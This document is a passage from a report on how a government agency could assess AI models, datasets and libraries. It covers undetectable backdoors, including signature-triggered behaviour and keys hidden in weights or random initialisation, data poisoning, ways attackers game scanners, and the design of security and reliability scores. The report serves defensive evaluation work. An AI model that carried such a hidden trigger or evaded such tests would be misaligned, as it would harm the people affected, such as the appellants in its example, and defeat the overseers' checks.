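The first kind of tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker takes any working model and adds a part that checks each input for a valid digital signature. If the input is a letter, for example, small choices of spacing and punctuation could carry the signature. When the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to see the hidden behaviour. The proof assumes that forging signatures is infeasible, the same assumption that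 makes signed software and models trustworthy.

A tester who can open the file might notice the added part. Reese and colleagues consider changes to a model's structure fairly easy to find, because most models use well-known designs that a buyer can compare them with.

The second proof deals with a tester who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers certain methods that start from a large set of random numbers and learn on top of them. The attacker uses the correct algorithm and data but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden key. Telling them from ordinary random numbers requires solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no fast program can solve. An attestation that accurately recorded only the code and the data would miss the attack, so it would also have to show where the random numbers came from.

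Modern language models learn differently, so the second proof does not apply to them directly, but they may still be vulnerable. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that hides a key by writing it straight into a model's weights.

These results rule out a test that finds every backdoor. Existing tests may still be useful against less sophisticated attackers, and every backdoor in TrojAI was of a simpler kind.

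A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Reese and colleagues say that the 2022 proof gave evidence that mitigation could be practical, and that it influenced their own move towards mitigation. The signature example shows why removal without detection is plausible. Forging a signature is infeasible, but changing any part of the signed message makes the signature invalid. If the agency converted every letter to plain text with standard spacing and punctuation, it would destroy any signature hidden in those details without having to look for one. An attacker who expected this could hide the signature in the choice of words instead. Kaneko also cites theoretical work from 2025 on "oblivious defence", which means removing backdoors without detecting them.

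The agency could not easily confirm that this approach had worked. NIST could measure how often a trigger still succeeded after a repair because its own evaluators had planted it, but someone who has repaired an unknown backdoor has no known trigger to test. Some methods, such as adding random noise during training, offer a mathematical guarantee, but Reese and colleagues still list provable removal among the problems for future research.

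Kaneko's narrower reply applies to attackers who can only supply examples with false labels. If those examples are enough to teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of correctly sorted examples can run the same training and get a program that recognises it too. The argument does not cover poisoned inputs the attacker has specially optimised, or an attacker who edits the weights.

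The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the agency lacks before an attack. The result would be more useful after one. If clerks found several hundred misplaced appeals, staff could use them and ordinary letters to train a filter to catch any more that arrived.

The agency can therefore defend itself better against someone who poisons its public dataset than against a dishonest publisher of its base model. Someone who poisons the dataset can change only the examples, which staff can inspect and replace if necessary. A dishonest publisher controls the training process and the weights, and could in principle plant a backdoor that no test would reveal. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor when the model comes from an unknown account than when it comes from a publisher the agency has good reason to trust.

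## What a security score would have to measure

A backdoor test, a signature and a publisher's record are evidence about different dangers. The security score that Lohn proposed would summarize them for agencies with little time. NIST could calculate such a score in many ways, but agencies could use it only if they knew what it measured and how often such scores are wrong.

### NIST's guidance on measurement

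*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) is the first volume of SP 800-55, which covers how organisations measure their own security. It uses the word "measurement" only for numbers that can be understood outside the assessment that produced them, such as the percentage of a system's authorised accounts that belong to current employees (98% in the guide's example). A rating of "level 3" is different because it stands for a set of qualities that somebody has chosen to call level 3.

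By this standard, "the scanner catches 90% of malicious files" is a measurement, but a security score of 7 out of 10 is a ranking unless its makers can say what they counted to get 7.

Schroeder and colleagues also want measures to be accurate, dated and in standard units. A test should give the same result when a different evaluator runs it or the same evaluator repeats it. These are sensible requirements for a component score too. But the guide is mainly for organisations that want an accurate picture of their own security, while a publisher may want a good score for a bad component. A score for other people's components therefore has to meet further requirements, and existing software scores show how hard that is.

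### Scores already in use

OpenSSF Scorecard is the current form of Google's Scorecards tool, which rates how carefully people run a software project. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 checks, each with a result from 0 to 10. The total is an average weighted by risk, with weights of 10 for critical risks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

Three other scores rate individual flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using fixed questions such as how complex an attack would be and whether it needs a user's help. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attacks on the flaw will be observed in the next 30 days. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) proposed a NIST measure that uses a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attacks on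 it have already been observed.

Model hubs also have ratings. Hugging Face labels some scanned files "caution" or "unsafe", and each label at least applies to a particular file and danger. The completeness scores that Erfan and colleagues calculated for models on the same hub measure only how much documentation there is.

CVSS, EPSS and NIST's measure can rate only recorded flaws. An undiscovered backdoor has no record, so these scores could not serve the purpose Lohn had in mind, though agencies can use them for libraries.

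### The exact version, the threat and the use

A score should apply to one version of a component, identified by its hash. Scorecard rates a whole project. LiteLLM's rating would probably have been the same the day before the March attack and the day after, because the malicious releases changed the package but not how the maintainers worked.

The score should also refer to a particular threat. If the agency's model comes in a safe file format but nobody has tested it for backdoors, readers can't tell which threat "8 out of 10 for security" covers. It is clearer to estimate the chance that the file runs hidden commands when a program loads it, and to assess backdoors separately.

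The intended use matters because the same weakness can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a registry of internet domain names. Its contents are public, so there is no point in measuring secrecy, but accuracy and availability are essential. NIST could not score every component for every use, but it could define a few standard settings, such as a model that reads text from strangers on a server with no outside connection. CVSS already lets organisations adjust a score for the importance of the affected system.

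### Error rates and base rates

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the test is wrong and what share of all components is bad (the base rate).

Suppose 1 model file in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious files but also flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 files, 100 are malicious. The scanner flags 90 of these and 999 of the 99,900 clean files, so about 8% of the 1,089 flagged files are malicious. Of the 98,911 files that pass, 10 are malicious, or about 1 in 9,900.

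This is an application of Bayes' rule, which SP 800-55 includes among its methods:

P(malicious | flagged) = P(malicious) × P(flagged | malicious) / P(flagged) = 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.01089 ≈ 0.083

The same scanner gives very different results at other base rates.

| Share of files that are malicious | Malicious share of flagged files | Malicious share of passed files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 in 11 |
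| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1 in 980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 99,000 |

The top row resembles TrojAI, where about half of the models had backdoors. If a detector's warnings were right about 99% of the time in such a test, about 11 out of 12 would be wrong when only 1 model in 1,000 was malicious. A model that passes is more likely to be clean when malicious models are rare, mainly because nearly all the models were clean to begin with. In the 1-in-1,000 case, passing the scan makes a model about ten times less likely to be malicious.

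NIST would therefore have to publish both of a test's error rates and the base rate it assumed. For malicious files, Ali and Case's large search gives a rough base rate of about 1 in 3,500 models, though their tool will have missed some. Backdoors are much harder to count, because a model that researchers consider clean may contain one their tests cannot find. Schroeder and colleagues warn that Bayesian results may be of little use if the prior information is inaccurate. When the base rate is this uncertain, it would be better to show results for several plausible rates than to choose one.

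### Missing evidence and uncertainty

Missing evidence can inflate a security score. Scorecard used to give some projects full marks on three checks because they lacked the files those checks examine, according to *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025). It now records –1 for an inconclusive check. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) explains that this keeps the missing result from lowering the total.

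That is an improvement, but the total still doesn't show how many checks it is based on. Zahan and Williams collected Scorecard results for 146,951 packages from npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript code. The check for signed releases was inconclusive for almost 98% of them, and the check for pinned dependencies was inconclusive for 72%. Two projects could both score 6, one based on 17 checks and the other on eight.

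The developers of EPSS had a related problem, described in a list of questions and answers that Mell and Spring reproduce. A security company that has not seen attacks on a flaw does not know whether there have been any. When the developers tried including past attacks among the model's inputs, the model learned to treat "not seen" as "not attacked" and gave those flaws very low scores, so the developers left past attacks out. As a result, EPSS can give a low score to a flaw that attackers are known to be using, and its developers tell people to rely on the direct evidence in such cases.

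If the publisher of the agency's base model doesn't say what data it was trained on, the result for poisoned data should be "unknown", because a middling score of 5 would be misleading. SP 800-55 mentions replacing missing values with the average of the others. That is reasonable when a sensor fails at random, but a publisher may have a reason to withhold information, and giving it an average score would reward it for doing so.

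Known results need a margin of error too. One of the newer file scanners missed none of the 92 malicious files in its test. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. This margin accounts for chance but not for the possibility that next year's malicious files will be unlike the 92 tested.

### Expiry and gaming

Scores can change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores of a flaw published on 19 December 2025. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9, from an outside source, and an EPSS score of 0.035. By day 30, NIST's vulnerability database had replaced the outside score with 8.8, and the EPSS score had risen to 0.638. In March, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

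A component's score should have an expiry date that depends on how fast the evidence changes. A library's score might last a few days, because people keep finding flaws in old versions. The result of a backdoor test on a stored model could stay valid for several months, but NIST should withdraw it early if someone publishes a way to evade the test.

Attackers will also try to earn good scores. Many of Scorecard's checks cover things that a project's maintainers control, so someone planning an attack could write a security policy, turn on automatic testing and keep the project active, much as Jia Tan spent two years doing useful work on XZ Utils. Some of this work would improve the software, which is a point in Scorecard's favour, but none of it would reveal the maintainer's intentions.

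Gaming also invalidates error rates. In the example above, the scanner caught 90% of malicious files. If attackers ran the scanner themselves and altered their files until it caught only 30%, about 1 in 1,400 passed files would be malicious instead of 1 in 9,900, but the published score would not change.

NIST could keep some test inputs secret, as it did with the models in TrojAI. This conflicts with the principle that others should be able to repeat a measurement. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, let several independent laboratories hold the secret inputs, and release each set after it is retired. NIST should also limit how often a publisher can submit the same model, since unlimited attempts would let an attacker work out what the tests look for.

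Schroeder and colleagues advise that, where possible, the person who collects the data should not be the one who owns it. CVSS scoring often lacks this separation. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data for 2025, outside organisations, which can include the maker of the faulty product, supplied the score for 63% of flaws. NIST supplied it for 20%, and the rest had no score the researchers could use. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would no longer routinely add its own score if an authorised outside organisation had already provided one.

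### How the existing scores compare

None of the four software scores meets all the requirements.

| Requirement | Scorecard | CVSS | EPSS | NIST's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A project, not a release | One flaw | One flaw | One flaw |
| Threat | Many, mixed together | Severity of the flaw | Attacks in the next 30 days | Attacks in the past |
| Intended use | Ignored | Optional adjustment | Ignored | Ignored |
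| Missing evidence | Left out of the total | No score | Estimated from other information | Lowers the estimate |
| Uncertainty | No margin | No margin | A probability without a margin | A lower bound, with an unknown margin |
| Expiry | Periodic updates | Occasional changes | New score every day | New score every day |
| Gaming | Maintainers control many checks | The maker may supply the score | Anyone can add online mentions, one of its inputs | Same weakness as EPSS |

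EPSS comes closest, largely because it predicts a specific event within a specific period. That also lets people check whether the predictions come true.

### Whether the scores predict vulnerabilities or attacks

Zahan and Williams found that npm projects with higher Scorecard totals had fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities. Each extra point was associated with 1.4 fewer, and the average project had 16.4. The link remained when they compared projects of similar size, age and popularity. But it may be partly circular, because one of the checks in the total counts unfixed vulnerabilities.

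Higher total scores did not reliably go with faster repairs. Among about 22,000 packages with suitable data, projects with above-average totals took roughly 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies than similar projects with lower totals, against an average of about 1,085 days. The pattern reversed for large, new and popular projects.

Zahan and Williams set out to improve on an earlier study of 2,422 packages, which had found more vulnerabilities in projects with better practices. They attribute this result to its small sample and its failure to account for differences between projects. Another possible reason is that careful people find more flaws. In their own study, too, projects that reviewed code changes had more known vulnerabilities than similar projects that did not. Both studies counted vulnerabilities, so we can't tell from either whether a high total score makes an attack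 like the one on Event-Stream less likely.

Researchers can check CVSS and EPSS scores against which flaws attackers later used. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since severity and likelihood are different things. The paper also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had ever scored above 50% on EPSS before CISA added them. A 50% threshold is a demanding test for a rare event. If a forecaster gives 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each and attackers use 50 of them, the forecasts are accurate even though none was above 50%.

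Martinuz and Ceravolo's test is closer to the choice a busy agency faces. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, looked at each one's scores after 30 days, and selected the 5% that each system ranked highest. They then counted how many of these entered CISA's catalogue in the next 180 days, and repeated the test for 15,141 flaws from early 2026.

| | 2025 flaws | Early 2026 flaws |
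|---|---|---|
| Selected by each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later entered the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40, so both systems did better than chance in 2025, and EPSS did much better. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which was ahead. In 2025, 3,743 flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, but the list had room for only 1,678 of them, so the order of publication determined which ones got in. Breaking the ties differently could have raised CVSS's result to nine at most.

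Even on the better list, from EPSS, only 16 of the 1,919 flaws (0.8%) entered the catalogue, because of the same base-rate problem.

CISA's catalogue is an incomplete record of attacks, though. It had 1,228 entries in December 2024, while *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) refers to evidence of around 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. That evidence includes failed attempts, so the two figures count different things, but some of the apparent false alarms were probably real attacks. The study also used version 4 of EPSS. Version 5 was released on 15 June 2026 and is a 23% improvement, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS.

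NIST's own measure has had less testing. Mell and Spring compared it with CISA's catalogue and found that even a list of every flaw it gives a probability above 10% would include at most 60% of the catalogue. They say the margin of error is unknown and have asked companies for the data needed to measure it.

Checking a score for models would be harder still. EPSS covers hundreds of thousands of flaws, and security companies watch for attacks on them every day. But if a repository held 5,000 components and 1 in 1,000 was bad, it would contain only about five bad ones, and some of those might never be discovered. NIST could get more evidence by secretly submitting models in which its staff had planted backdoors and counting how many the evaluators caught. This would measure performance only on the kinds of backdoor NIST knows how to make, but it would be far better than no check.

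### Combining the scores of several components

The agency's managers may want one score for the whole system, which has a model, a dataset and several libraries. If the library that opens attachments scores 2 and the other four components each score 9, the average of 7.6 looks fairly good even though an attacker needs to exploit only that library.

Averaging scores also requires the steps on the scale to be equal. SP 800-55 associates medians and percentiles with rankings, and averages with scales that have equal intervals. Nobody has shown that going from 2 to 3 on a security scale reduces risk by as much as going from 8 to 9.

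Scorecard's total has the same weakness within a single project. Under its published weights, a project with ten or more unfixed vulnerabilities could still score about 9.3 if it got full marks on every other check.

Taking the lowest score avoids this, because the system with the weak library would get a 2. However, the lowest score ignores the number of components. To account for it, evaluators need probabilities. If each of five independent components has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The three methods can rank the same systems differently.

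| System | Average risk | Worst component | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five components at 1% each | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| Four at 1% and one at 20% | 4.8% | 20% | 23% |
| 305 at 0.1% each | 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% |

The last system has as many components as Transformers has dependencies. It is the most likely to contain something bad, even though it looks safest by the first two methods.

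Combining the probabilities this way assumes that the components fail independently, which is wrong if one maintainer's stolen password gives access to all five. In that case the true figure for the first system could be as low as 1%. NIST's measure of likely exploited vulnerabilities uses the same formula to combine a flaw's EPSS scores over time. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, 20 scores that never exceeded 0.16 produced a probability of 0.70. Mell and Spring warn that if the scores are not really independent, the formula could amplify small errors in them.

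The result also depends on which components belong in the calculation. For example, staff could leave out the charting library once it ran on a separate machine.

Probabilities work best where tests have known error rates, as some file scans do. Where evaluators have only ratings, agencies should look at the lowest rating and the number of components. An average is hard to justify when one bad component is enough to compromise the system.

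### One number or separate results

A single number is easy to put in a contract, and a buyer can use it to sort hundreds of models quickly. But the buyer can't tell from it whether a model passed a weak test or was never tested. Schroeder and colleagues caution that one measure may not provide enough information to decide about risk, although they also advise organisations to start with few measures.

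The alternative is a short list with one result for each threat. With invented results, the entry for the agency's base model might look like this:

| Threat | Result | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file after release | No sign found | Valid signature from the expected account | If the account changes hands |
| Hidden code runs on loading | No sign found | Safetensors file with no Python code beside it | December 2027 |
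| Backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase | No sign found | Search that missed 17 of 100 planted backdoors, so a miss rate of about 11% to 26% | June 2027 |
| Other backdoors | Unknown | No test with known error rates | When a test exists |
| Poisoned training data | Unknown | Publisher names no dataset | If the publisher replies |

An agency that will use the model for routine letters might accept the two unknowns, while one that handles appeals might not, and neither could make that decision for itself if it saw only a single score.

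Several results can also confuse people. Koscinski and colleagues found that the four systems they compared gave conflicting answers about which flaw to fix first. The lines in the list above cannot conflict in that way because each deals with a different threat. NIST could still offer a simple summary by publishing minimum results for each standard setting and stating whether a component meets them.

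A more basic objection is that any published score creates false confidence, even with careful caveats. People may stop doing their own checks once a government agency has approved a component. Attackers would also have a strong reason to get one bad model approved, because so many agencies would then trust it. Some evidence supports the worry about labels. Digregorio and colleagues found that a name like "safe mode" strongly affects how secure people feel.

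But without a score, agencies are likely to choose components by download counts, a familiar publisher or a hub's warning labels, none of which comes with an error rate. A published result that includes "unknown" where it applies should mislead people less than those habits do. NIST could test this before publishing anything. It could give groups of purchasing staff the same evidence about the same models, some with planted faults, and show one group a single score, another the separate results and a third no rating. If staff who saw one form of rating chose more of the faulty models than staff who saw none, the objection would hold for that form.

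A single estimate may eventually be good enough for libraries, because researchers can check it against records of past flaws and attacks. No formula can produce a meaningful number for models, because their largest risks would still be marked "unknown".

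## What a reliability score would have to measure

A base model that passes every security check may still send half of the agency's letters to the wrong office. Lohn wanted researchers to score reliability as well, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already defines it as an item's ability to do what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. The definition appears in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) and comes from an international standard. NIST is now revising the framework.

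Measuring reliability in this sense requires first stating the requirement, the period and the conditions. The agency might require the model to send 95% of letters to the right office throughout 2027, provided the letters arrive as scans in English. The same model file could meet that requirement there and fail it at another agency that receives different kinds of letters.

The framework treats accuracy and robustness as related properties. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, and robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when circumstances vary. A reliability score would cover the conditions a user expects, while a security score would cover deliberate attacks.

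Each type of component needs its own measures.

| Component | What to measure | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Share of wrong labels; how well the records cover the expected cases | Definitions of the categories; source and dates of the records |
| Model | Error rates for each kind of input; how much harm the errors do | Exact file, settings, and the software that prepares the input |
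| Library | Defects; whether the same input gives the same result | Version, hardware, other libraries |

### Wrong labels and missing cases in datasets

RVL-CDIP is a public dataset for a task close to the agency's. It has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices, and most researchers who build document classifiers test them on it. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label. The rate ranged from 1.5% for CVs to 31.3% for letters, so the overall figure would be far too low for an agency that cares only about letters. The dataset's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach had to write some before they could judge the labels.

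The best published result on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, but the model's true accuracy must be lower if 10.5% of the test labels are wrong. Even if the model was right every time it disagreed with a label, it classified only about 91% of the pages correctly and gave the same wrong answer as the label on the rest. Such matches are more likely because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Some of the wrong labels may also follow a consistent pattern in the original archive, which a model can learn.

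ImageNet has similar problems. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the test pictures in its most widely used version, which has 1,000 categories. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the pictures showed objects from more than one category. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional image classifiers and by 5% to 6% for language models that can read pictures. Part of the increase comes from accepting any of several correct answers. The difference between the two groups suggests that the old labels made the language models look worse than they were.

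Labelling errors can become more concentrated when someone builds a harder test from an existing one. The makers of ImageNet-Hard used an existing model to select difficult pictures, and some of a model's apparent mistakes are correct answers to mislabelled pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a sample of 598 pictures. Accepting the corrected answers that two judges agreed on, as well as the original ones, raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

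The agency could check its public dataset by having staff relabel a random sample of 500 of the 20,000 letters without seeing the existing labels. If 50 of the existing labels turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, plus or minus about 2.6 percentage points. Staff can make mistakes too. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, when trained annotators reconsidered difficult pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted its answer about half the time. Two people should therefore label each letter separately and discuss any disagreements.

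A dataset can have correct labels and still lack some of the kinds of documents an agency receives. The pages in RVL-CDIP, for example, come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and date from roughly the 1950s to 2006. A dataset's score could include a breakdown of its contents, such as the age of the pages or the share that are handwritten, but only the agency can compare that breakdown with the mail it receives.

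### What accuracy leaves out for models

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models automatically on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton replied that the draft focused too much on accuracy. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks may fail at the same tasks in every run or at different ones each time, but its accuracy is the same either way. If the letter-sorting model always failed on handwritten letters, the agency could give those to clerks, but it couldn't do this if the mistakes were random.

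Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) divides reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result
- robustness, for example to a reworded request
- predictability, or whether the system can recognise when it is likely to be wrong
- safety, or how much harm its failures do

The researchers measured these for 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The findings, which the researchers call preliminary, are about agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Consistency is less of a concern for a model that only picks an office, because the same file with the same settings will normally pick the same office each time.

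Predictability could be useful to the agency. Suppose the model misroutes 40 of 1,000 letters, and 32 of those 40 are among the 100 letters it is least confident about. If clerks sorted these 100 by hand, eight mistakes would remain in the other 900. A slightly more accurate model with unhelpful confidence figures could leave more mistakes even if clerks sorted the same number of letters.

Wrong answer keys distort this measure as well, because they make a model that confidently gives the right answer look overconfident. The Princeton researchers found that predictability improved for almost every agent once they removed tasks with known grading errors.

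### Defects and reproducible results in libraries

For a library, an evaluator can count known defects, run the library's tests, and check that the same input produces the same output on different machines. Requiring identical output can be too strict, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the study behind the Princeton comment, mentions such effects as one source of inconsistency. The agency could instead require that each test letter go to the same office on every machine, and investigate any that doesn't.

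A library with no obvious defect can still affect accuracy a great deal. The RVL-CDIP dataset contains only images, so a model that reads text needs an optical character recognition (OCR) engine to extract it. When Larson and Leach switched engines but kept the same model design, accuracy changed by 4.1 to 8.3 points. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a family of document models, had improved accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. An agency that compares published scores without checking which OCR engine each test used may be comparing the engines more than the models.

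### Why a benchmark result may not carry over

A reliability score would have to measure how well a model performs on documents from another source. When Larson and Leach tested this, models that used only the image of a page lost 14 to 28 points, while those that used the text lost 3 to 4. The agency therefore has some reason to prefer a model that reads text. The losses may occur because models learn shortcuts. Lawyers had stamped identification codes, which letters from the public don't have, on 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP. A program given only the features of these codes chose the right category 69% of the time, and a leading model lost 11 points without them.

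A base model's published score does not describe a fine-tuned version, which often has a different task. The fine-tuned version's accuracy also depends on the new training data. Larson and Leach retrained 13 models after fixing the dataset's defects, and the models' accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. That comparison also reflects corrections to the test pages, so it does not isolate the effect of better training data. The agency needs to test its own fine-tuned model on letters it kept out of training.

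Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it can run on a cheaper computer. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.3% before compression and about 78% in each of three 4-bit versions. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a drop of at most 3.1 points across five models, but also that the ways they failed changed.

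Compression can also ruin a model. Huginn, an unusual language model that runs the same block of layers several times, solved 42% of a set of school mathematics problems at full precision. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) reports that a version with 3-bit weights solved 3%. Running the second half of the loops at full precision raised that to 40%. The agency should therefore test any compressed copy separately.

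A reliability score would have to account for conditions that change after testing. Suppose an agency's model sorts 96% of typed letters correctly but only 70% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the post is handwritten, overall accuracy is 94.7%. If an office closes its online form and the handwritten share rises to 25%, accuracy falls to 89.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. With separate scores for typed and handwritten letters, each agency could calculate the accuracy for its own post. Agencies could not use those scores to predict how the model would do on a new kind of letter, such as complaints about a benefit introduced after the test set was collected.

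### How much a test result can prove

Even a test with no mistakes leaves some doubt about the failure rate. Suppose the agency tests its model on 1,000 letters chosen at random from its post and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 600 failures a year for an agency that receives 200,000 letters annually. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the agency would need to test about 30,000 letters without finding a mistake.

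The limit is much looser for rare kinds of letter. If only 20 of the 1,000 were appeals and all 20 were handled correctly, the failure rate for appeals could still be as high as 14%. The agency should therefore test many more appeals than a random sample would contain, and report their results separately.

Small differences between models are also hard to establish. Say one model gets 92% on 500 questions and another gets 90% on 500 different ones. The standard error of the difference is:

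√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points, either way. The first model could be anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 5.5 points better, so the scores are weak evidence for choosing it. If the scores stayed the same, each model would have to answer about 1,600 questions before the interval excluded zero.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because the comparison then depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the first model alone was right on 20 of 500 questions and the second alone on 10, the difference would still be 2 points, but the margin of error would shrink to about 2.1 points.

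### NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics

In February 2026, NIST published guidance on such calculations, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that could have been asked. Generalised accuracy normally has the wider margin of error, because the evaluators might have picked harder or easier questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

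Keller and colleagues also recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their tests on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods. It can also show patterns that are lost in an average. According to NIST's *New Report*, the language models scored about 83% on both a set of puzzles about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy puzzles, their results on the table puzzles were more consistent when the same puzzle was repeated but varied more from one puzzle to another.

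This guidance could supply the margin of error for a component score and a clear statement of what the result applies to, but it covers only models. "Similar questions" means questions similar to those in the benchmark, so the margin does not account for the difference between tobacco company papers and letters from the public. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators would have to disclose and check. If the answer key is wrong, a larger sample only measures agreement with that key more precisely.

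Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, deals with the mismatch between a benchmark and a user's task. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. A test built this way could suit the agency that designed it well, but an agency with different requirements could not simply reuse the score.

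### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data they have never seen. Keeping the data secret prevents the kind of overlap found in RVL-CDIP. Organisations can also offer unpublished data and a task to find out how leading models perform on it.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, and in all of them a model receives text and images and answers in text.

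| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The evaluation period was due to begin in August, and the platform started with results from a single model. NIST (2026) plans to expand the platform to hundreds of tests in four phases without fixed dates. For each result, it will publish the dataset, task, model name, measure, score and uncertainty, which is most of what a reliability score for a model needs. The list lacks a hash of the exact file.

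The agency could offer NIST a few thousand old letters with carefully checked labels. It would learn how several models handle the kind of mail it deals with, and developers could not train on those letters. The agency would first have to settle how NIST would protect them. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to treat submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data, but the road map lists enough security for such data as a feature of the finished platform, so it may not be in place yet.

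AITE does not grade datasets or libraries or test for backdoors, and a publisher who never submits a model will have no result. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says a result is not an endorsement. For now, AITE is a good example of how to run a reliability test, but it has no result that would help the agency choose a letter-sorting model.

### A reliable component that is not secure

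Suppose the agency compares two models and, unusually, knows everything about both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters sorted correctly | 96% | 84% |
| Appeals from clients of one legal charity | Always last in the queue | Treated like other appeals |
| Reliability | Good | Poor |
| Security against planted behaviour | Bad | Good |

Somebody planted a backdoor in Model A, and its trigger is a sentence that the charity prints at the bottom of every letter. The charity sends 20 appeals a year among the agency's 200,000 letters, so the backdoor affects 0.01% of them. A random sample of 1,000 letters has only about a 10% chance of including one of these appeals, and one failure would lower the measured accuracy by just 0.1 points. Every client in those appeals could therefore miss a deadline even though Model A's good reliability score was correct.

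Reliability tests weight failures by how often they normally occur, but an attacker chooses which failures occur. If the trigger were a phrase anyone could type, the attacker could also cause failures as often as they liked by sending more letters containing it. The test result would no longer apply under those changed conditions.

Datasets can have the same problem. Scattering 200 wrong labels at random among the 20,000 public letters would give an error rate of 1% and probably do little harm. The 200 poisoned "amber lantern" letters would give the same error rate but could plant a backdoor.

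## Accepting, restricting and monitoring a component

After staff have checked a component, someone has to decide whether the agency will use it, usually with incomplete evidence. That person may know that a model file is authentic and contains no code, but not what data the publisher trained the model on or whether it has a backdoor that the tests missed.

### From evidence to a decision

The agency can accept the component, accept it with restrictions, replace it with another that does the same job, or refuse it and do the job some other way. Staff could weigh the evidence in this order:

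1. Look for anything that rules the component out, such as a legal exclusion, an invalid signature, malicious code or a file that the scanner cannot read.
2. List the remaining threats and mark each one as tested or unknown.
3. For each unknown, work out the worst the component could do in this particular system.
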